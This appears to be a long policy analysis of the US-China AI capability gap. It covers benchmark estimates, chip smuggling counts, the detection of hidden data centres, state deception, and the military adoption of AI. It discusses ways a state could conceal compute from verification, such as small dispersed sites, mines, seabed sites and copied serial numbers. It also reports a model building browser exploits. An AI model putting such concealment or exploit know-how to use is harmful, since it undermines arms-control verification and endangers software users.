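Other evaluations in 2026 point to an American lead of several months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cyber capability, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber scale.

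| Period or release | Chinese model | Measure | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Best at each date | ECI | 7 on average, range 4–14 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 | UK AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
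| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 | Mantell and Stewart |

The estimates of 8, 6 and 5 months come from different models and two different scales, so they are not enough to conclude that the gap is steadily narrowing. Most of them also describe the gap around a strong Chinese release, when it is smallest. Suppose Chinese laboratories set a new national record every three months, and each record is five months behind on the day it appears. The gap then grows to eight months before the next release and averages six and a half. A ministry that measures the gap only after big launches will underestimate it, but can avoid this by measuring every quarter on fixed dates.

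The American frontier has since moved quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November. That is about 13 points above the estimated score of Mythos Preview seven months earlier. At the previous pace, the gain would have been about 8 points. Chinese laboratories would have had to speed up as well to keep the gap steady.

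An estimate of the gap that reassures one government can encourage its rival. A CNAS report put China 3 to 12 months behind. The Chinese site Huxiu published a translation titled *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which presents the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they are losing on two fronts. An editor's introduction warns that the report is an American projection and does not represent objective fact.

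### Task length, automated research and cyber capability

A gap in months shows who is ahead, but not what the models can do. Three other indicators help with that.

Task length, or time horizon, is how long a skilled person needs for a task that a model completes unaided half the time. Researchers time human experts on tasks of different lengths, run the model on the same tasks, and find the length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. METR popularised the measure. Unlike a percentage score, it has no fixed maximum, and a minister can understand it without knowing about benchmarks. scaling01 estimates that time horizons in software engineering double about every four months.

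A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how much computing the testers allow. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study in which the best models of early 2026 had a horizon of just over three hours on hacking tasks. When the researchers let one of them process far more text on the tasks it had failed, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Published horizons are therefore comparable only if the testers allowed similar amounts of computing.

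The more recent joint British and American evaluation tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two most reliable models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts, and K3 in one of ten. By the 50 percent rule, the leaders had passed 20 hours on this task. A real intrusion would be harder, because the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

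Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise any slow timeline once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They consider the automated share of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of sudden gains, and in early 2026 they were still urging laboratories to develop a standard way to measure it.

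The share of research work done by AI could climb steadily for years and have most of its effect on research speed at the end. Suppose research consists of steps done one after another, and AI does its share in almost no time. If AI does half the work, research goes only twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half. At 90 percent, it goes ten times as fast. A rise from zero to 10 percent therefore adds only about a tenth to the speed, while a rise from 80 to 90 percent doubles it.

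The evidence is patchy. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate measures the effect on speed, not the share of the work. Epoch ran a direct test, giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart report that the best did well at coding and data analysis but fell short on designing experiments and interpreting results. No model could reliably meet Epoch's standards, and open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. According to scaling01, however, K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. This is a small part of AI research, but it is useful to a laboratory short of chips.

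In cyber, the level of capability can matter more than the gap. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for security flaws in Firefox before those fixes had reached users. As Bogaart and colleagues describe, the model worked out the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, even though it was half a year behind the frontier. It failed against Chrome. On Epoch's cyber scale, GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, against 171 for the leaders. The ministry should record both scores, because the gap bears on the balance of power and the lower score indicates what anyone with some money can now attempt by downloading a model.

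### Weak tests and tuned models

Planners can correct for some distortions in the scores. Saturation is the easiest to spot. On one of CAISI's school mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98 percent and the much stronger Mythos Preview 95 percent, so the test can no longer rank them. Other tests are faulty. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

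It is harder to tell whether a laboratory has trained its model on the questions or tuned it to a familiar type of test. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose questions Z.ai had never seen. A large difference between public and private scores in the same field is a good warning sign of such training or tuning. But K3's strong result on private office tasks shows that tuning does not account for all Chinese progress.

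The way testers run a model can also change its score. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had written for those tests. In the cyber tests, CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on American models to measure their full ability. This is the right comparison for judging what a state could do with its own companies' models, but the safeguards would block members of the public more often.

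### Copying by distillation

Distillation from American models also makes the gap harder to measure. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations. DW reports that Beijing calls the accusations baseless. It also quotes Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, who credits K3's success largely to talent, infrastructure and resources. She does, however, compare distillation to teaching students to pass tests without fully understanding the subject.

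The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's poor cyber results support the accusations, but they do so only weakly. A model copied from answers about ordinary work might well be bad at hacking, but so might one that Moonshot had trained honestly for office work and coding. The likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1. The American companies' records of who sent their models millions of questions would be better evidence, but outsiders cannot check them.

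If distillation is important, it mainly affects the forward-looking gap. A laboratory that learns from the leader's answers can follow closely, but it has nobody to copy once it catches up. It may also fall back if the leader cuts off access. Two laboratories that are both five months behind today could therefore have very different prospects, and the ministry should ask how a laboratory narrowed the gap before assuming that it will overtake the leader.

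### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these measurements use a model's release date, which may be well after the model was first useful. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April, though scaling01 notes that the February version may not have been identical. If a Chinese laboratory released its models as soon as they were ready, a delay like Anthropic's would make the Chinese laboratory look six weeks closer than it was. scaling01 thinks that longer safety testing in American laboratories could account for about a month. Chinese laboratories may also hold models back, so the correction is the difference between the American and Chinese delays.

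In July scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had already finished training GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, and that K3 looked level with the two companies' models partly because these newer ones were unreleased. Both were public by October, when Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166, compared with 160 for Fable 5. The releases and scores are consistent with scaling01's suspicion but don't show when training ended.

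The broad measures put the public gap at roughly five to six months in mid-2026. Adding six weeks for internal use gives about six and a half to seven and a half months, so the ministry's assumption of nine months was probably too long. The six-week correction will change, though. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, Chinese models would catch up with the public frontier within months, and the lead would appear to vanish on every published measure even if it was actually growing. The ministry therefore needs to ask domestic companies when they first used each model internally, and to plot those dates alongside the public release dates.

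## Tracking chips, power and secret programmes

The ministry can ask companies at home when they first used a model, but Chinese laboratories have no reason to tell it. The ministry can still track the chips, electricity, money and skilled people that a laboratory needs before it can train a model. Factories make the chips, and builders start on the data centre, long before there is a model to test. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a large training run is a fairly visible industrial event that can leave evidence before the model is complete.

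### Earlier warning, but weaker

A country cannot train a frontier model without enough chips, but one that has them may be using them for something else, such as recommending videos. Daley therefore treats compute as a warning indicator, not a measure of capability. Reasoning models can also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, with no new training run to observe. Better algorithms also let the same number of chips do more. At the threefold annual improvement that CSIS cited, a laboratory with a third of the leader's chips can do next year what the leader does now.

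AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a proposal for an American-Chinese deal to slow AI development, tries to estimate how a project's speed depends on its chips. Its best guess is that a project with a tenth of the research compute would take six times as long to get through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. Nobody has a perfect count of a rival's chips, and by this estimate even a perfect count would leave the rival's speed uncertain by a factor of more than two.

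### How many chips China has

Analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods. The first starts with chips allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were shipped to China. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of them. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. Epoch AI discounted the total for possible error, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. It guessed, partly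 from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling, with a median of 25 percent. This gave an estimate of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China, where reselling the chips is legal, by the number of chips each seems to sell. This gave about 700,000.

The two estimates agree, which is encouraging, but they are not fully independent. Both use press investigations, and several of the same smugglers appear in both sets of cases. Averaging the estimates also narrowed the published range, which is probably too narrow if they share errors. Earlier estimates add less confirmation than they seem to. CNAS (2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 percent range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate a total of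 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI modelled its count of dealers on CNAS's work.

Trade records give firmer evidence of much smaller amounts. The research group C4ADS (2026) used them to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case. Such records are good evidence of the routes but weak evidence of the total amount.

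Epoch AI says the 300,000 allegedly smuggled chips equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled chips brings China's total to roughly 1.9 million, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 million from the uncertainty about smuggling alone. The American company xAI had about as much compute as the smuggled chips in that central estimate, so China's total was about three times xAI's. China held 8 or 9 percent of the world's total.

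The count leaves out chips abroad that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, which American rules generally allow. Stockpiles also make it harder to estimate future supply from current production. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stored restricted components before controls took effect, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC helped produce more than three million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, for Chinese firms.

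### Buildings, money and people

Epoch AI also maps the large data centres where chips run. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch estimates their capacity from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and aerial or satellite images of cooling equipment. One kind of record is not enough, as xAI's Colossus 2 shows. The data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, but xAI put turbines for it across the state border in Mississippi.

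American companies often advertise their largest sites. Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Hyperion data centre in July 2025, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes. An analyst studying China has fewer announcements and permits to work from, so relies more on satellite images. These show how much heat a building could remove, which limits how many chips it can run, but not whether the chips have arrived or what they are being used for.

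Capital spending can give still earlier warning, because companies order equipment before they install it. In a footnote, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes Microsoft and OpenAI discussing a $100 billion computer, while Alibaba and ByteDance each invest tens of billions of dollars a year. These figures are rough, with no error ranges, and they compare a plan with annual spending. A dollar also buys less in China if it is spent on smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that these resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the same budget buys half to two-thirds as many.

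Researchers' movements are harder to interpret. A cluster of specialists leaving universities for one unnamed employer would be a strong sign of a new project. But when governments restrict movement, an analyst can learn very little from an absence of departures. In 2026 Beijing blocked an American buyer from acquiring Manus, an AI start-up that had moved its headquarters to Singapore. A consultant quoted in The Spectator Australia read this as a declaration that Chinese AI talent and technology were not for sale to American companies. If more Chinese researchers now stay at home, the ministry should not conclude that Chinese laboratories have become more attractive.

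### The missing fission papers

Researchers can also reveal a secret programme when they stop publishing. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited the university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger, and he wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing about fission in the American and British journals, which had previously published a lot about it. The best-known people in the field had stopped publishing. Flerov concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

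Flerov was right about the secrecy. The physicist Leó Szilárd had campaigned for it, and from 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back papers on fission. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one historical assessment that Szilárd's efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success. By Flerov's account, the secrecy itself showed attentive readers that there was something to hide. Soviet spies had also sent Stalin reports of British bomb research since 1941, so it is hard to say how much Flerov's letter contributed to the Soviet Union restarting its own work later in 1942.

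Flerov's inference worked because he knew what the journals would normally contain. If physicists had never published much about fission, he could have learned nothing from their silence. Silence was very likely if the Americans had a bomb project, but it was also possible without one, because the war had moved many physicists to radar and other military work. Suppose the chance of silence was 0.9 with a project and 0.3 without. The likelihood ratio would be 3, enough to raise a prior of 20 percent to 43 percent.

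That distinction matters for AI. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a huge military complex could house secret data centres. It concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but says the Chinese Communist Party would hide any evidence of a covert programme. Even so, the lack of evidence does not count in favour of a programme. If concealment were perfect, the lack of evidence would be equally likely with or without a programme, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. If concealment were imperfect, the lack of evidence would count slightly against a programme. Conversely, Generous and colleagues warn that the absence of public disclosures about dangerous breakthroughs "should not provide comfort", which is fair because other countries would try to keep such breakthroughs secret.

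An AI company that stops publishing is usually weak evidence of a state programme, since companies do this to protect their products. A ministry would learn more if a research group that used to publish freely suddenly disappeared from journals and conferences, and no company seemed to have hired its members.

### A date that was four years out

American intelligence had the reverse problem after the war, because it knew about the Soviet bomb project but not when it would succeed. Its July 1949 estimate gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August, and a CIA memorandum repeated both estimates three weeks later, on 20 September.

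The analysts had relied largely on one input, uranium, and believed the Soviet Union was short of good ore. But Soviet-controlled mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia eased that shortage, and spies supplied part of the bomb's design. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that espionage most likely sped up the Soviet programme, although the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it. Analysts could misjudge Chinese AI in much the same way if they miss smuggled chips or ignore what a laboratory has copied.

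The form of the estimate made the error worse. From a "most probable date", a planner could not tell whether the chance of a test by the end of 1949 was 1 percent or 20 percent, and those would justify very different preparations. The "earliest possible" date depended on the same beliefs about ore, although the phrase suggests a physical limit. The ministry would do better to write down the dates by which it thinks an event has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening, and to note beside the first date the assumption that keeps it from being earlier.

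The Americans did detect the test quickly. On 3 September an Air Force plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive debris, and President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The United States had set up the detection flights even though its official estimate put the bomb years away, so it could detect the test despite the bad forecast. Training an AI model releases no such debris, however, so anyone looking for a covert AI project has to find the machines, the people or the suppliers.

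### How large a project could a state hide?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares what an outsider would notice at sites of different sizes. The power figure for the largest site comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
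| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Very large cooling and power equipment | Good, and hiding it is difficult |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | A cooling plant far too big for the building | Fairly good if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Low |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes from one satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test did not include deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

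The chip count gives a rough upper limit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more investigation could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which would still be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips.

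*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a frontier-scale data centre on the seabed might escape detection once it was running. Satellites would be more likely to detect its construction, if analysts watched cable-laying ships and fabrication yards. Large training runs also need technicians to replace failed parts by hand, which is extremely difficult underwater. A data centre in a disused mine would be much easier to maintain and could have its own generators, and its builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining.

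### How the chance of detection grows

If the ministry has a 5 percent chance each month of spotting a particular hidden site, its chance of having found the site after *n* months is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14 percent after three months, 46 percent after a year and 71 percent after two years. A short project could therefore finish before the ministry noticed it. Daley observes that a monitoring regime that finds a run only after the model exists and someone has copied it "provides information, not a warning".

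This formula overstates the chance of detection if the ministry doesn't know how well the site is hidden. Suppose the monthly probability of detection is equally likely to be 10 percent or zero. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance of detection within two years is only 46 percent, because a perfectly hidden site will never be detected. After two years without a detection, the ministry should think it less likely that a site exists, and more likely that any existing site is very well hidden.

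Larger secret projects are easier to find because they use more power, order more parts and employ more people. If each person who knows about a project has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it in a year, the chance of a leak that year is 10 percent with a staff of 100 and 63 percent with a staff of 1,000. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, which describes people as the most likely source of leaks in any secret project. A covert AI project might need far fewer people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests rewards for informants, like those of an American financial regulator, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

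An evader can respond by splitting the project into small sites. This helps only if the difficulty of finding each site rises faster than the number of sites, which seems to be the case below 10 MW. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) models inspectors who use electricity data to choose which buildings to visit and want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one covert site within two years. For a training run of 10²⁵ operations, they would need 329 inspections a year if the evader used a single site of 2,048 chips. With 13 sites of 16 chips each, they would need 24,112, or 73 times as many. That is still fewer than the 30,000 workplace inspections a year by OSHA, the American safety regulator. Raising the target to 99 percent would take about 1.4 times as many inspections.

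Those inspectors need an agreement that lets them in. A ministry acting alone can use satellites, spies and trade records, but it cannot see a rival's electricity bills or send drones over its territory. Estimates of detection under a treaty are therefore unreliable for judging detection today.

Several weak sources together can have a good chance of finding a secret site. For example, satellites might have a 40 percent chance of revealing it within a year, supplier records 30 percent and human sources 20 percent. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.34, so the ministry has a 66 percent chance of finding it. Moving the site into a mine might cut the satellites' chance to 5 percent and the combined chance to 47 percent. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) consider supplier records promising because data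 centres need many specialised components besides chips, but they warn that spreading training across many small clusters would make most of these methods less effective.

AI Futures Project gives the most explicit combined estimate. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before a deal and that the United States enforces the deal competently. On those assumptions, it estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. That is more than all the chips China had bought legally or made by the end of 2025, because the project assumes that the world will have far more chips by the time of the deal.

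Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives a more reassuring version of the claim, expressing confidence that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips would be in monitored sites. That figure is a share of China's chips, while the 1.4 percent figure is a share of the world's compute. If China held a tenth of the world's compute, hiding 1.4 percent of the world's total would mean hiding 14 percent of its own.

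In its scenario, AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would stay hidden and progress fast enough to win at less than 10 percent. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* also says it is highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. Both organisations favour the agreements whose enforcement they assess, and AI Futures Project says its staff had different intuitions about covert projects. The estimates help show which assumptions matter, such as how early the diversion starts, but the ministry should not adopt 10 percent as its own figure.

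### Denial, deception and deliberate disclosure

A rival can plant false evidence as well as hide a project. Allen told Congress about smugglers who learned that inspectors were coming to check Supermicro servers that were already in China. The smugglers copied the servers' serial numbers and attached them to other equipment, so that the servers appeared to be where they should be. An inspector who relied on serial numbers would have recorded full compliance.

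States also exaggerate their strength. The Soviet air force is usually said to have flown the same few bombers past foreign observers more than once at an air display near Moscow in 1955. American estimates of future Soviet bomber numbers rose sharply, and the United States built more bombers. Photographs from U-2 spy planes later showed that the Soviet force was much smaller than the estimates had implied. The flypast was easy to fake, but the photographs covered airfields that the display's organisers had not prepared for observers.

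A government may have several reasons to show or exaggerate a capability. A weapon can't deter rivals who don't know about it. A reputation for strength can attract allies and investors, improve a bargaining position, or lead a rival to spend money on the wrong defence. Some disclosures are accurate and serve a domestic purpose. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had built the atomic bomb. It did so partly to settle what scientists could discuss in public, but Soviet physicists also studied the report closely.

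Chinese AI companies have reason to overstate their results, because they want customers and officials to think their models are strong. They also have reason to understate how many restricted chips they use, since admitting to smuggled ones would invite enforcement. Both distortions make a company look more efficient than it is, so the ministry's leading indicator, the compute needed for a given score, is biased downward.

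The planners already prefer indicators that are hard to fake, but they should work out what faking one would cost before relying on it. For example, a state might want to appear to be running 100,000 H100-equivalents. The real servers would cost about $1.8 billion at the prices in the Supermicro case. Imitating their power use and heat by running 130 MW of heaters for a year would cost $57 million at $50 a megawatt-hour, about 3 percent as much. Heat and power alone would therefore not expose the bluff. Chip deliveries and results on private tests would be much harder to fake. Heat is more useful for finding a real cluster that a state is trying to hide, because the state has to release the heat somewhere.

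A deceiver who feeds several separate sources can still fool the planners even if they check for double counting. For each indicator, they can also note who controls the evidence and what that person wants the ministry to believe, then look for confirmation from someone with a different interest.

The planners apply this to their most important signpost, a strong Chinese model that needed a tenth of the usual compute. The obvious evidence would be the laboratory's own report. But if the report left out smuggled chips or chips rented abroad, and these supplied half the compute, the true figure would be a fifth and the signpost would not have occurred. Before multiplying any odds by four, the planners ask for a second estimate of the compute, based on the laboratory's known chips, data centres and foreign cloud contracts.

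## Tracking military adoption

The ministry now puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months. That figure compares laboratories, and armies may take much longer than that to adopt new models. If American forces needed 30 months to get a new model into everyday use and Chinese forces needed 18, Chinese units would have an equivalent model 25 months after the American one first appeared (7 + 18), five months before American units had theirs. Chinese units would be ahead whenever their forces adopted models more than seven months faster than American forces did.

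### Why armies absorb electricity, or AI, slowly

Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies change many parts of a military, but only after a delay, and partly through their effects on industrial production. Their main case is electricity, which armies and navies used for searchlights, telegraphs, gun firing and radio jamming. Its effect came from the accumulation of such uses.

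Militaries took decades to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless in 1900, and the German air force got a complete set of radio equipment only in 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but needed about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Skilled people were also scarce. In 1942, Britain created a corps to maintain electrical and mechanical equipment, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 members.

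Industrial production mattered as much as combat in the First World War. Britain had 154 aircraft when the war began, and by the end its factories, helped by cheap electricity, were building 30,000 a year.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Russia pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904 and made good electric mines, but it had few electrical engineers and imported critical parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans could read that army's marching orders. Russian submarines, which required a narrower set of skills, came much closer to matching Britain's, so general backwardness does not fully explain Russia's weakness in military uses of electricity. But this is one comparison of two countries, and the submarines also depended on German engines.

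The political scientist Michael Horowitz puts more weight on the adopting organisation. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and how much an organisation must change to use it. Rich states can buy expensive equipment, but a force with rigid habits may fail to adopt even a cheap innovation. In 2018 he suggested that commercially driven AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces, but that obstacles such as the cost of compute might prevent this. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army with one dynamo had not yet adopted electricity. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as adoption, so an analyst should define the term before trying to measure it.

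Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. That date looks too late, because they wrote before hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots, and they acknowledge that adoption may be getting faster. AI could also do some of the skilled work for which electrification lacked workers, though it could less easily get senior officers to give up authority or separate commands to share data.

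### The case for a sudden weapon

A weapon that a small team can operate from a data centre would avoid most of these delays. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) of RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. He defines AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The first of his five problems is that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to strike back through its own networks.

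An attacker would have trouble knowing beforehand whether such a strike would work, because a full rehearsal on the real target would reveal the plan. The victim might also retaliate with missiles. But a leader who believed the weapon would work might use it anyway, and a rival who feared it might strike first. Davis (2019) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* that the mere perception that one side has AI that can locate mobile missiles and other strategic forces could upset deterrence.

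A sudden shift could also come through science. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. A decade later, the field would have advanced by a century. When the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines entered service, the science would already be 50 years past what the submarine's designers had to expect at the end of its life. The example leaves out the time a navy would need to build and deploy the sensors. That would take years, but probably fewer than replacing a submarine fleet.

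Most of those who expect sudden change also allow for gradual change. Mitre's second problem is a gradual shift in the balance of power, and he cites Horowitz's book for the view that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation, because the technology is no use to a military that cannot absorb it.

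The ministry cannot rule out either course, and they leave different traces.

| What to watch | If AI spreads slowly through the forces | If a sudden weapon is possible |
|---|---|---|
| People | Technicians and officers trained each year; engineers hired from civilian firms | A few leading specialists in hacking or sonar leave for one unnamed employer |
| Models | Ordinary units have a recent model on their own networks | A laboratory reserves an unreleased model for the state; private tests show a jump in cyber ability |
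| Money | Repeat orders; spending on maintenance and training | Heavy computing use with no visible customers |
| Organisation | New manuals, promotion paths and maintenance units | A small cell that reports directly to the leadership |
| Industry and science | Monthly output of drones and missiles | An abrupt advance, or abrupt silence, in one field such as undersea sensing |
| Likely warning time | Years | Weeks or months |

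A low adoption reading in the middle column is almost no guide to the right-hand column. A state whose army still runs its logistics on paper could have a formidable cyber weapon. The ministry therefore assigns the two sets of indicators to different people. Those tracking adoption report annually, and those tracking the right-hand column call immediately if an indicator changes.

### What Chinese procurement records show

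The largest open collections of evidence on Chinese military AI come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves.

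The PLA asked for tools to find ships and submarines, interfere with satellites, predict unrest from news and social media, and make and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small, and suppliers often had three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as a sign of prototyping, but say they cannot tell whether any request led to a working system that the PLA adopted.

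*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 contract award notices from the same two years, with 1,560 winners. Of the 338 organisations that won at least twice, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, though state firms and defence-linked institutes took 11 of the top 15 places. The 2,090 notices that included a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. If China spends $300 billion a year on its forces, the $535.5 million is less than a thousandth of its military spending over the two years.

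The number of awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16 percent increase, but their counts give 20 percent. There are about a third as many awards as requests, but this ratio can't be read as a success rate because the two collections do not match document to document and both omit classified work.

Such records are hard to check. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual documents because they are sensitive. A Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld found that Chinese military affiliates were seeking and using Huawei's AI chips, but Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown, another research group, had seen.

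More recent records suggest the PLA is at least trying out general models. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee cites procurement documents for servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in a command system. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA also used such models in cyber training, and people linked to a military cyber unit repeatedly visited the model developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The report does not disclose what they discussed. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents in which military researchers trained Chinese systems on the outputs of American models. Papers and patents are evidence of research, but many never lead to equipment.

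### Official assessments and American forces

The Pentagon's latest annual report on Chinese forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), judged that Beijing had been catching up in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Planners should treat that judgement as evidence of capability rather than adoption, because a country can catch up in models without giving them to its soldiers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) concentrates on threats over the next year, so slow adoption could continue through many annual assessments without ever looking urgent.

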